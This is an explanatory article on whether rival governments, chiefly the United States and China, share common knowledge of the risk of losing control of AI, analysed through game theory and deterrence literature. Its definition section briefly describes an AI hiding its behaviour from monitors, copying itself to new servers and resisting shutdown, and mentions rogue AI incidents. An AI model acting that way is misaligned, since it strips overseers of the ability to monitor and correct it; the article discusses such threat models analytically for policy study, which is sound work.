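# Common knowledge among rival governments of the risk of losing control of AI

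## What does it mean for rival governments to have common knowledge of a danger?

In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge between two parties when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two governments may each privately fear that the same kind of AI system will escape human control, while each assumes that the other is untroubled. Both then know of the danger, but it is not common knowledge between them. This lack of common knowledge matters most between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, because a government that thinks only it is afraid has little reason to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, includes a scenario of this sort, in which both states would rather pause together than race together, but each still fears that the other will exploit its pause.

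### The danger itself

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written under a mandate from several governments, defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens a user, as one early system did, falls well short of this definition as long as its operator can still switch it off.

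Such a scenario needs three conditions at once. First, an AI system would have to be able to hide its behaviour from the people monitoring it, carry out long plans on its own, and keep running when others try to stop it, for instance by copying itself to new servers. Second, it would need a propensity to use those abilities against human control, perhaps because somebody instructed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a small example of misalignment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Third, the AI's deployment environment would have to give it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do.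 An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgment may be out of date, since later that year the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cited "recent rogue AI incidents" as a reason for the two governments to talk.

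All of this concerns *active* loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people gradually lose control without any AI resisting them, because they rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions. If officials in one capital have runaway agents in mind and officials in the other are thinking of over-reliance, both can endorse a sentence about "loss of control" and share little understanding of the danger. Definitions vary even within the active kind. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe raising loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, and define it as the risk that AI becomes too autonomous and too capable for humans to reliably oversee and correct. That threshold is lower, since somebody might still be able to shut down a system that nobody can reliably oversee. Remarks on US-China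 discussions in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), list the clarification of terminology among the topics, alongside loss of control.

### Knowing, and knowing that the other knows

A first-order belief is about the world, such as the belief that a certain kind of AI system could escape control. If both governments know this, they have mutual knowledge of it, even if neither knows that the other does. A higher-order belief is about what someone else believes, such as Washington's view of what Beijing fears, or of what Beijing thinks Washington fears. If *K*(*E*) means "both governments know *E*", then mutual knowledge is *K*(*E*), and the next level is *K*(*K*(*E*)), meaning both know that both know *E*. Common knowledge requires every level of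 this infinite series to hold.

The extra levels can change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a picnic example, a variant of a puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood printed in 1953. Two of the diners, Cathy and Mark, have barbecue sauce on their faces, and everyone can see every face except their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring, but Cathy and Mark both reach for a napkin at the second.

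Cathy could see Mark's face, so she knew that the cook's sentence was true before he spoke it, and so did Mark. But she did not know whether Mark knew it, because if her own face was clean, he saw only clean faces. After the announcement, she knew that he knew. If Mark had seen only clean faces, he would have realised at the first ring that he was the messy one. He sat still, so Cathy could infer that he saw sauce on somebody, and since the others were clean, it had to be her. Mark reasoned the same way about her. Cathy could learn this from Mark's sitting still only because of the announcement, since without it he would have sat still whatever he saw. Similarly, a government can learn little from a rival's silence about a danger that nobody has yet named in public.

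The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full account of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), and he built it on events like the cook's announcement. In his definition, as set out in *Reasoning with reasons* (Vromen 2023), a fact is common knowledge when some state of affairs serves as a public basis for it. Everyone must have reason to believe that the state of affairs holds, it must indicate to everyone that everyone else has reason to believe it holds, and it must indicate the fact in question. When all the lights in a room go out, the darkness meets all three conditions.

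Lewis wrote of "reason to believe" rather than knowledge, which helps with the obvious objection that no mind could hold an infinite stack of beliefs about beliefs. People need only have reasons for those beliefs, which they can follow as far as they care to. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because what people commonly "know" in this sense may be false. This matters for a danger as disputed as loss of control, since two governments could openly share a fear of it and be wrong.

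On this account, the basis generates the higher levels only if the parties have reason to think that they share background information and standards of inference. Rivals may fail to meet this condition. Suppose an American company publishes an experiment in which its model copied itself to another server. Officials in Washington might take this as a sign that the danger is close, while officials in Beijing might see it as the company's bid for attention, or for rules that would hamper its competitors. The two sides would have drawn different conclusions from the same document, and each may suspect that the other has done so.

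Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, expressed the idea in terms of probability. Two people gain common knowledge of an event if both are present when it happens and see each other there. If they tell each other their probability estimates and trust each other, the estimates become common knowledge too. He proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

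Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree, as his counterexample shows. It has four equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 4, and an event that occurs in states 1 and 4. One person can tell only whether the state is in the pair {1, 2} or the pair {3, 4}. The other can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, the first person gives the event a probability of 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's figure. But the second person cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 the first person would not know whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1. The second person therefore doesn't know that the first knows the second's figure, so the figures are not common knowledge and the two continue to disagree.

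Another of Aumann's examples is closer to the situation of an intelligence service. Two people estimate the chance that a coin will land heads, starting with no view about its bias. One toss that lands heads should move the estimate to 2/3, and so should four tosses with three heads. Someone who hears only the other person's estimate of 2/3 therefore cannot tell how much evidence it rests on, and may be inclined to trust their own tosses more. A government that learns how worried its rival is, but not what evidence the worry is based on, faces much the same problem.

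People do misjudge each other's beliefs, including across borders. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) used six surveys from 2014 to 2016 to measure what people in the United States and China thought others believed about climate change. Both publics underestimated how many of their compatriots accept that global warming is happening. Americans in an unrepresentative online sample also thought that the Chinese public accepted climate science less than Americans did. In fact, 98% of Chinese respondents said that warming was happening, compared with about 75% in an American survey. When the researchers told a random part of another American sample the Chinese figure, support for climate policy rose as people updated their view of what others believed. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a belief and mistakenly assume that others do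 not. The study shows that the opening scenario describes a common kind of mistake, but not that Washington and Beijing are making it about AI, because a questionnaire cannot measure a government's beliefs.

### What it is for a government to believe something

A government may not have beliefs at all. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, criticised analysts for habitually explaining foreign policy as though each nation were one rational person, when the maker of policy is "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors". He compared the analyst to someone who watches a chess game on a screen and sees only the moves. The viewer naturally assumes that one player with a plan is choosing them, but they might come from a loose alliance of organisations that each move their own pieces by routine, or from several players who bargain over every move.

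"The government believes that AI could escape control" means something different on each of these pictures. On the single-player picture, it means roughly that the leader believes it. If organisations and their routines determine what a government does, it means that some office has the job of watching for the danger and has procedures for responding to signs of it. If policy comes out of bargaining, it means that the officials who hold the belief win their arguments about budgets and rules. A government can believe in one of these senses but not another. A president may be alarmed while the armed forces buy autonomous systems on a schedule set years earlier, or scientific advisers may be convinced but have no access to anyone who decides.

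A workable standard is that a government accepts a danger to the extent that the people and bodies able to change its AI policy act on the premise that the danger is real. Acceptance is then a matter of degree, and anyone who claims it needs to say who has accepted what. By this standard, shared concern among experts does not show that their governments accept the danger. According to the remarks from CISS, many experts on both sides have similar concerns, whatever their politics. That may well be true, but an American scientist who knows that a Chinese scientist is worried has not yet learned anything about either government's position.

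Outsiders have to infer from visible signs whether a government accepts the danger. Official documents are the easiest signs to find and to produce, but a sentence about runaway AI in a national strategy may reflect only the views of the ministry that drafted it. Spending shows more commitment but is often hidden. Kelly and colleagues point to a *Wall Street Journal* profile of the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which described a standing effort inside the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. If the account is right, officials are putting staff time into the problem. But Beijing would be learning this from a newspaper profile, and would have to judge how much of it reflected actual policy rather than the way the profile portrayed Bessent.

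Rules that a government imposes on its own developers are probably the most telling sign, because they may slow its side in the race. Even these are ambiguous, since a state may restrain its AI companies out of concern for jobs or censorship, or to assert its authority over them. Talks can also provide signs, such as whether officials raise the subject unprompted, how senior they are, and whether they return to it. A place on a summit agenda shows only that both sides were willing to include the topic, as they were with AI when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026.

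A government that shows no sign of fearing a loss of control over AI may still fear it. It can have good reasons to conceal the fear, since admitting it may expose a weakness in its own systems or reveal what its intelligence services have learned about someone else's.

### From evidence to conduct

For a danger to become common knowledge between two governments, and for that to make a difference, a chain of five things has to hold:

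1. There is a source of evidence, such as an incident, an experiment or a scientific assessment.
2. One government accepts what the evidence shows.
3. The other government accepts it too.
4. Each government can see that the other has accepted it.
5. Conduct changes as a result.

Much of the optimism about the United States and China rests on the first three. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (July 2026) argued that the major powers were beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks, while granting that the evidence was scattered. An analyst who compares statements from both capitals may discover mutual knowledge, but that does not make the officials concerned aware of it. The Center for American Progress wanted the two governments to use a dialogue planned for September 2026 to share their "mutual concerns"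 about loss of control. This advice makes sense only if both governments had those concerns and had not yet shared them.

Knowledge can also be one-sided. If a spy steals a rival's secret assessment, his government learns what the rival fears, but the rival does not know this and so cannot count on any response. If both leaders instead state their fears side by side, each knows that the other has learned of them, at least if each believes the other is sincere.

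A change in a government's conduct is weak evidence of whether it and its rival have common knowledge of the danger. A government might slow its AI companies because electricity is short or an election is near. It might also take the danger seriously, see that its rival does too, and still decide to go faster.

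## How does a rival's awareness of the danger change the choice to race?

A state that fears losing control of AI still has to guess what its rival will do, and a rival that sees little danger will probably race. A simple game theory model shows how the state's fear and its guess about the rival together affect its choice. The model's numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and don't estimate any real risk.

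### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race towards a very powerful AI system or hold back. Winning the race is worth 10 to a state, and losing it is worth −5. If both hold back, each gets 4. If AI escapes everyone's control, both get −20, whichever state caused the disaster. Let *r* be the chance that racing ends in such a disaster.

A state that races alone wins unless disaster comes first, so it can expect 10(1 − *r*) − 20*r*, or 10 − 30*r*. Its rival, which holds back, can expect −5(1 − *r*) − 20*r*, or −5 − 15*r*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, worth 2.5 on average, so each can expect 2.5(1 − *r*) − 20*r*, or 2.5 − 22.5*r*.

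| Risk of disaster (*r*) | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 0.25 | −6.5 | no level is enough |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | −2 | −8 | certainty |
| 0.3 | 1 | 4 | −4.25 | −9.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 4 | −8.75 | −12.5 | 0.29 |

At *r* = 0.1, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does: 7 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 0.25 instead of −6.5 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get 0.25 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. Better information about the rival doesn't change this, because racing is still the best choice for a state that is sure its rival will hold back.

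Once *r* rises above 0.2, racing alone is worth less to a state than joint restraint. Each state then prefers to hold back if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races, because racing gives it an even chance of winning. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both race.

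The effect depends on what a state thinks would happen if it raced alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show this with payoff tables for a race to AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one when they reduce the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers. Racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does until they also cut the value of racing alone, and they reach an assurance game by raising the value of joint restraint. So an official who blames the danger entirely on haste, and thinks a country with a comfortable lead could proceed safely, may still want to win a race despite dreading it.

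### Doubt about what the other believes

Suppose *r* is 0.3 and a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*. The state's expected payoff is 4*p* − 9.5(1 − *p*) if it holds back and *p* − 4.25(1 − *p*) if it races. Holding back is better when 3*p* is greater than 5.25(1 − *p*), or when *p* is greater than 7/11 (about 0.64).

Suppose both states know that *r* is 0.3, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other still believes it is 0.1. A state that believes *r* is 0.1 will race whatever the other does. Each state can therefore be at most 60% confident that the other will hold back, which is too low to justify holding back itself, so both race. Each gets a payoff of −4.25 instead of the 4 it would have received if both had held back, even though they agree about the danger.

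The same thing can happen one level up. Suppose Washington and Beijing each know that *r* is 0.3, and each has learned that the other knows it. But Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing hasn't noticed Washington's change of mind. In that case, Beijing still gives a 40% chance that Washington believes *r* is 0.1, and would race, as the previous case showed. Washington can then put at most 60% on Beijing holding back, so Washington races too. It races even though it knows Beijing is afraid, because it thinks Beijing may not know that Washington is also afraid. If Beijing has the same doubt about Washington, both race. The argument repeats at every higher level, so a secret briefing that settles one doubt can leave the next one in place.

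The states don't need certainty to avoid a race. With these numbers, restraint is still worthwhile if their doubts are below about 36%. Common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge, allows for such doubts. Full common knowledge makes it reasonable to expect joint restraint but doesn't guarantee it, since two states that each expect the other to race will still both race.

In the models of conflict in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025), the two sides eventually cooperate if their misperceptions are public, but can get stuck in conflict if their misperceptions are private.

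### Jervis and Kydd on mistrust

Political scientists worked out much of this logic for armies and navies. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) analysed how many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. He used Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but each may still fear that another will run after a rabbit, because the other "might not understand the situation", might lack self-control, or might fear that someone else is unreliable. A hunter who does not understand the situation is like the state that believes *r* is 0.1, and one who fears that others are unreliable is like the state that doubts its rival.

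He also found a government that had omitted joint restraint from its options. In 1903 a British army memorandum on building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared the results if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the case where neither did. It recommended building.

Misreading a rival's motives makes things worse. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, suggested to the Senate that only a guilty country would object to the NATO treaty. Jervis takes this as an example of a state that assumes its peaceful intentions are obvious, and so treats a rival's alarm as a sign of aggression. Similarly, if officials in Washington assume that Beijing must see the danger of AI as they do, they may attribute a Chinese decision to race to ambition, when the real cause is that Beijing thinks the risk is lower or is unsure how high Washington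 thinks it is. The opposite mistake is also harmful. Jervis points out that British leaders, who were alert to the security dilemma, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. In the example, a state that holds back because it wrongly assumes its rival shares its fears gets −9.5, the worst payoff at that level of risk.

Jervis also considered what each state believes about the other's beliefs. He argues that a state that wants cooperation should show that it plans to cooperate and convince the other state that it expects cooperation in return. He adds that it should stress or even exaggerate how bad deadlock would be. This is sensible advice for the state that follows it, but a rival that expects such exaggeration has reason to discount whatever that state says about danger.

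Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Trust plays no role in a prisoner's dilemma, where players cooperate only from fear of punishment. Kydd therefore studied states that cannot tell whether a rival wants only security or wants to expand, and asked how much trust a security-seeking state needs before it will cooperate. The 0.64 in the example is a similar threshold. A state that underestimates the danger behaves like one of Kydd's expansionist states, even if it wants only security. More hopefully, evidence may correct an estimate of risk more easily than it changes a country's ambitions.

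In Kydd's models, two states that both want only security can fall into a tragic spiral of hostility, but this is much less likely than a spiral in which one side really is a threat. He thought the start of the Cold War was the second kind. By the same reasoning, a government that sees its rival racing shouldn't be quick to conclude that the rival is secretly afraid of losing control. Kydd thought states could overcome mistrust by making sacrifices that an expansionist leader would refuse to make, such as Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s. For AI, the equivalent would be a sacrifice that a government with no fear of losing control would refuse.

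### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies less on trust between rivals. It considers superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argues that no great power would stand by while a rival used such a system to dominate it or lost control of the system. That power would threaten to sabotage the project, first covertly, then if necessary with open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear "mutual assured destruction". The three writers present it as a situation that may soon exist and that states could make more stable, and deny that they are calling for attacks.

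In the example, the threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. When *r* = 0.1, racing normally dominates. But if a sabotaged project leaves its owner with 0, racing alone is worth less than the 4 from joint restraint once the chance of sabotage passes 3/7, or about 43%. Even a state with little fear of losing control can then have good reason to hold back. It must believe that its rival would strike, though, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that each side's readiness to strike must be common knowledge.

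This shifts the problem of shared belief without removing it. A government will expect sabotage only if it thinks its rival sees the project as a mortal threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always a chance someone hasn't heard of it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer similar doubts about governments' foresight by saying that intelligence services spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it anyway, and that one should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. That may be prudent for an American planner, but it assumes the belief that is in dispute.

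Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives it a number. He splits the argument into three claims:

- China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, which he thinks about 70% likely.
- If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

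Multiplying these probabilities gives MAIM about a 25% chance of happening. He is cautious about the first claim partly because influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should raise China's awareness of the risks.

Other critics ask what would trigger the sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is unmistakable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI, develops this point in its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, but companies automate research gradually, and a foreign government can hardly see how far they have got. MIRI also argues that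 the plan is circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but would need those inspections to know when to carry it out. It would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and nobody has tested the threat. They also expect automated research to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

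In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival sabotages. The example supports them if halting is also worth 0, because a state then loses nothing by racing and hoping to escape sabotage. The threat of sabotage deters a state only if it gains something by stopping, above all its rival's restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats are useful even against a state determined to race, since they force it to spend on defences and push it away from the riskiest methods. In MIRI's experience of tabletop exercises, players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both AI programmes slowed down but carried on. This gives some support to both sides.

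RAND has also published gentler alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, arguing that states race because they expect the first mover to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A state that could ride out a rival's success would lose less by coming second. If the loss from coming second is 1 instead of 5, the confidence a state needs to hold back at *r* = 0.3 falls from 0.64 to 0.56. Two states with the 40% doubts described earlier could then both hold back without changing their beliefs about each other.

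### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. If so, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. An AI that could overpower any army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the sudden leap in ability needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a well-informed state should prefer joint restraint even to being the only one racing.

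Their payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a two-sided race and 0 for holding back alone. A state with these payoffs does better by holding back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. The final table in *Against racing to AGI* implies a threshold of one third, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. All three sets of payoffs describe an assurance game, but the trust required varies widely. The worked example requires more trust because it makes being beaten so much worse than an even race.

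Katzke and Futerman's argument needs a stronger assumption about the rival's beliefs than the one they make. They define a well-informed state as one that knows about the military advantage. A state could know that and still underrate the risk of losing control, which would return it to the case where *r* = 0.1. They would presumably answer that a rational state will infer the danger from the advantage. But its rival must also be confident that it has done so, and they end the paper by describing mutual understanding of the dangers as something still to be achieved.

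A government that recognises the danger may still choose to race, as one of their own illustrations shows. They imagine an America on the brink of superintelligence that sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, and a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build the system and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. If America regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build the system.

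Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and block cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* had already argued that imperfect inspection may be enough, because in an assurance game a state cheats only if it suspects the other of cheating. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors can tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI by its enormous data centres, though they concede that more efficient or more widely distributed training could make this harder. MIRI's criticism of MAIM raises another difficulty. General improvements in AI, such as better programming, also bring new capacities for AI research, so a project might look civilian until quite late.

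### What the model leaves out

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. For AI, the assumption of equal risks is especially doubtful. Each government may think its own engineers are careful, and put *r* at 0.1 for its own project and 0.3 for its rival's. Both could then agree in public that racing is dangerous, and each would still race. Unequal chances of winning also matter. If one state would win a two-sided race 80% of the time, at *r* = 0.3 it needs 74% confidence in the other's restraint to hold back, while the weaker state needs 41%.

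The example also uses the same *r* for one racer as for two. If the risk were 0.1 with one racer and above 0.4 with two, each state would most like to race alone, but would rather lose than race against a determined opponent. Game theorists call this Chicken. A rival's fear then gives a state a reason to race, because a frightened rival will probably back down. Jervis lists pretending not to understand the situation among the tactics that Chicken rewards, so a government's apparent indifference to losing control of AI could be a pretense.

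Private gains can undo the effect of awareness even when the national interest is clear. At *r* = 0.3, racing is again the dominant strategy if profits, budgets or promotions make it worth more than 3 extra points to decision-makers. Restraint is also harder with more players. If a state faces three rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all three do so is only 51%.

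Repeated dealings can instead encourage cooperation. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes how states that will meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection, provided they can tell which has occurred. Jervis likewise recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that a betrayal does little harm and each side can see what the other does before continuing. Two governments could try this with limits on AI training, renewed every few months. But if either came to think its rival's next system would decide the contest, it could no longer count on a later round in which to punish a breach.

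## How much shared knowledge is enough, and can messages create it?

Governments can reduce doubts about each other's fears by exchanging messages. Washington could tell Beijing that it fears losing control of AI, Beijing could confirm that it has understood, and Washington could acknowledge the confirmation. Each message would remove one more doubt and produce what some researchers call shared knowledge, which stops at a finite number of levels. Computer scientists and economists have shown that shared knowledge can fall far short of common knowledge, but also that rivals can cooperate with somewhat less than common knowledge.

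### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the basic difficulty in 1978, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analysed it in terms of who knows what. In the example, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. If both attack at once they win, but if only one attacks it loses. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost in the dark or be captured, though on this night he gets through every time.

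General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and B receives it. But A does not know that the message arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A can't yet commit. B therefore sends back an acknowledgement. Once it arrives, A knows that B knows the plan. Now B is in doubt, because A will not attack without the acknowledgement and B cannot tell whether A has it. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but each delivery adds only one level of knowledge, and A would not know whether this latest message had arrived.

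Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that they attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost, so the message was unnecessary. The same argument removes each earlier message until the plan needs none, which is impossible because B would never have heard of the attack. The only plan that ensures neither division attacks alone is for neither to attack.

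The result holds for any group in which any message may fail to arrive. Messages cannot make a fact common knowledge in such a group unless it would have become so without them. But if both generals can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Halpern and Moses trace the difference to simultaneity. Everyone in the group has to learn something at the moment a fact becomes common knowledge, and a messenger can inform only one general at a time. The cook's announcement at the picnic worked because all the diners heard it together. Telling each of them the same thing in secret would not have helped.

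### The electronic mail game

Gray's generals insist on certainty, but real ones might settle for good odds. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players who weigh the odds can still fail to cooperate. His game fits the payoff example from the previous section. Suppose *r*, the chance that racing ends in disaster, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, and only Washington learns which. If it is 0.3, Washington's computer automatically sends Beijing a message, and each side's computer automatically confirms every message it receives until one is lost. If each message has a 5% chance of being lost, 19 will arrive on average before one is lost.

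If Beijing receives nothing, it concludes that *r* is probably 0.1, and races. If Washington knows that *r* is 0.3 but receives no confirmation, either its own message was lost (a 5% chance) or the message arrived and the confirmation was lost (95% of 5%, or 4.75%). Given that no confirmation came, there is about a 51% chance that the message was lost, in which case Beijing races. Washington can therefore be at most 49% confident that Beijing will hold back. At *r* = 0.3 it needs to be 64% confident to hold back itself, so it races.

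Next, suppose Beijing has received the first message, sent its confirmation and heard no more. By the same calculation, there is a 51% chance that the confirmation disappeared, in which case Washington races, as the previous step showed. So Beijing races too. The same reasoning applies to every later message. After a hundred deliveries, both governments know that *r* is 0.3 and know it to dozens of levels, but they still race. More reliable computers don't help, because even if only one message in a million disappears, the sender of an unconfirmed message should think it slightly more likely that the message was lost than that the reply was. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, found that the failure persists with more realistic timing and with more than two players, and may persist when the players choose whether to send messages.

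The confirmations cause much of the difficulty. Suppose instead that the two governments had agreed on a single warning with no reply. After sending it, Washington would be 95% sure that Beijing had received it, well above the 64% it needs. If the warning arrived, Beijing would know that *r* was 0.3 and that Washington planned to hold back. Both governments could therefore plan to hold back, with a 5% risk that the warning would be lost and Washington would hold back alone.

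### Common p-belief

The single warning works because it keeps doubt small at every level. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) made this idea precise. An event is common *p*-belief if both sides give it a probability of at least *p*, both give a probability of at least *p* to the fact that they both do, and so on without end. When *p* is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

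An equivalent test avoids the infinite series. It requires a situation in which both sides think the event at least *p* likely. Whenever that situation arises, both sides must also think it at least *p* likely to have arisen. The arrival of a single final warning passes at *p* = 0.95, since Beijing is then certain of it and Washington is 95% sure. The endless confirmations fail at *p* = 0.64, because somebody is always waiting for a reply and thinks there is only a 49% chance that the last message arrived. One such level is enough to fail the test, even if dozens of others hold with certainty.

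In the payoff example, when *r* = 0.3, each state needs to be about 64% confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Common p-belief is therefore enough for joint restraint if *p* is at least about 0.64. Suppose both states know that *r* is 0.3, and it is common p-belief at this level that they both know. If each plans to hold back in these circumstances, each can be at least 64% confident that the other recognises them and will hold back too. The 40% doubts described earlier do not meet this condition even at the first step.

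### Almost identical estimates

So far, anyone who knew *r* knew it exactly. In practice, each government would rely on its own scientists and spies, and their estimates would differ slightly. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson studied what they called global games, in which chance sets the payoffs and each player observes them with some error. Even very small errors can rule out restraint over a wide range.

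Suppose each state's estimate may be off by up to 0.01 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A state with an estimate below 0.2 races whatever it expects of its rival. If a state's estimate is 0.21, there is a one in eight chance that its rival's is below 0.2, so it can be at most 88% confident that its rival will hold back. At *r* = 0.21 it needs 95% confidence to hold back itself, so it races too. A state with a slightly higher estimate also races, because its rival's estimate may be 0.21, and the same reasoning then applies to higher estimates.

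Doubt stops spreading at the point where a state that sees even odds of its rival racing does as well by holding back as by racing. A state at the edge of the spreading doubt thinks its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be lower than its own, in which case the rival races, or higher, in which case it holds back. If the rival holds back, restraint beats racing by 4 − (10 − 30*r*), or 30*r* − 6. If the rival races, racing beats restraint by (2.5 − 22.5*r*) − (−5 − 15*r*), or 7.5(1 − *r*). At even odds, the two choices are equally good when 30*r* − 6 = 7.5(1 − *r*), so *r* = 0.36. Game theorists call the choice that does better at roughly even odds risk-dominant, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare.

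| Risk of disaster (*r*) | If *r* is common knowledge | If each state has only a private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Both race | Both race |
| 0.2 to 0.36 | Joint restraint is possible | Both race |
| Above 0.36 | Joint restraint is possible | Joint restraint is possible |

When the risk *r* is above 0.36, both states can hold back, but they are not forced to. In the games that van Damme and Carlsson analysed, players end up at the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero. For that result to guarantee restraint above 0.36, there would have to be some level of risk at which restraint was best even against a rival that raced. Confidence in the rival's restraint could then spread from that level to lower ones, just as doubt spreads to higher ones. With these payoffs no such level exists, because racing against a racing rival yields 7.5(1 − *r*) more than restraint at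 every *r* below 1.

Better intelligence would not help two states at *r* = 0.3, because the odds at the edge would stay even however accurate each private estimate became. A published estimate of 0.3 might help, even if it was rougher than their private ones, provided each state relied on it and knew the other did too. If they still gave weight to their private estimates, some of the doubt would return.

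### What people do with shared knowledge

All of this assumes players who follow a chain of reasoning to its end. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) reports four experiments on how ordinary people behave, with 1,033 participants according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Each participant played a butcher or a baker. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. Making hot dogs was worthwhile only on days when the price was high.

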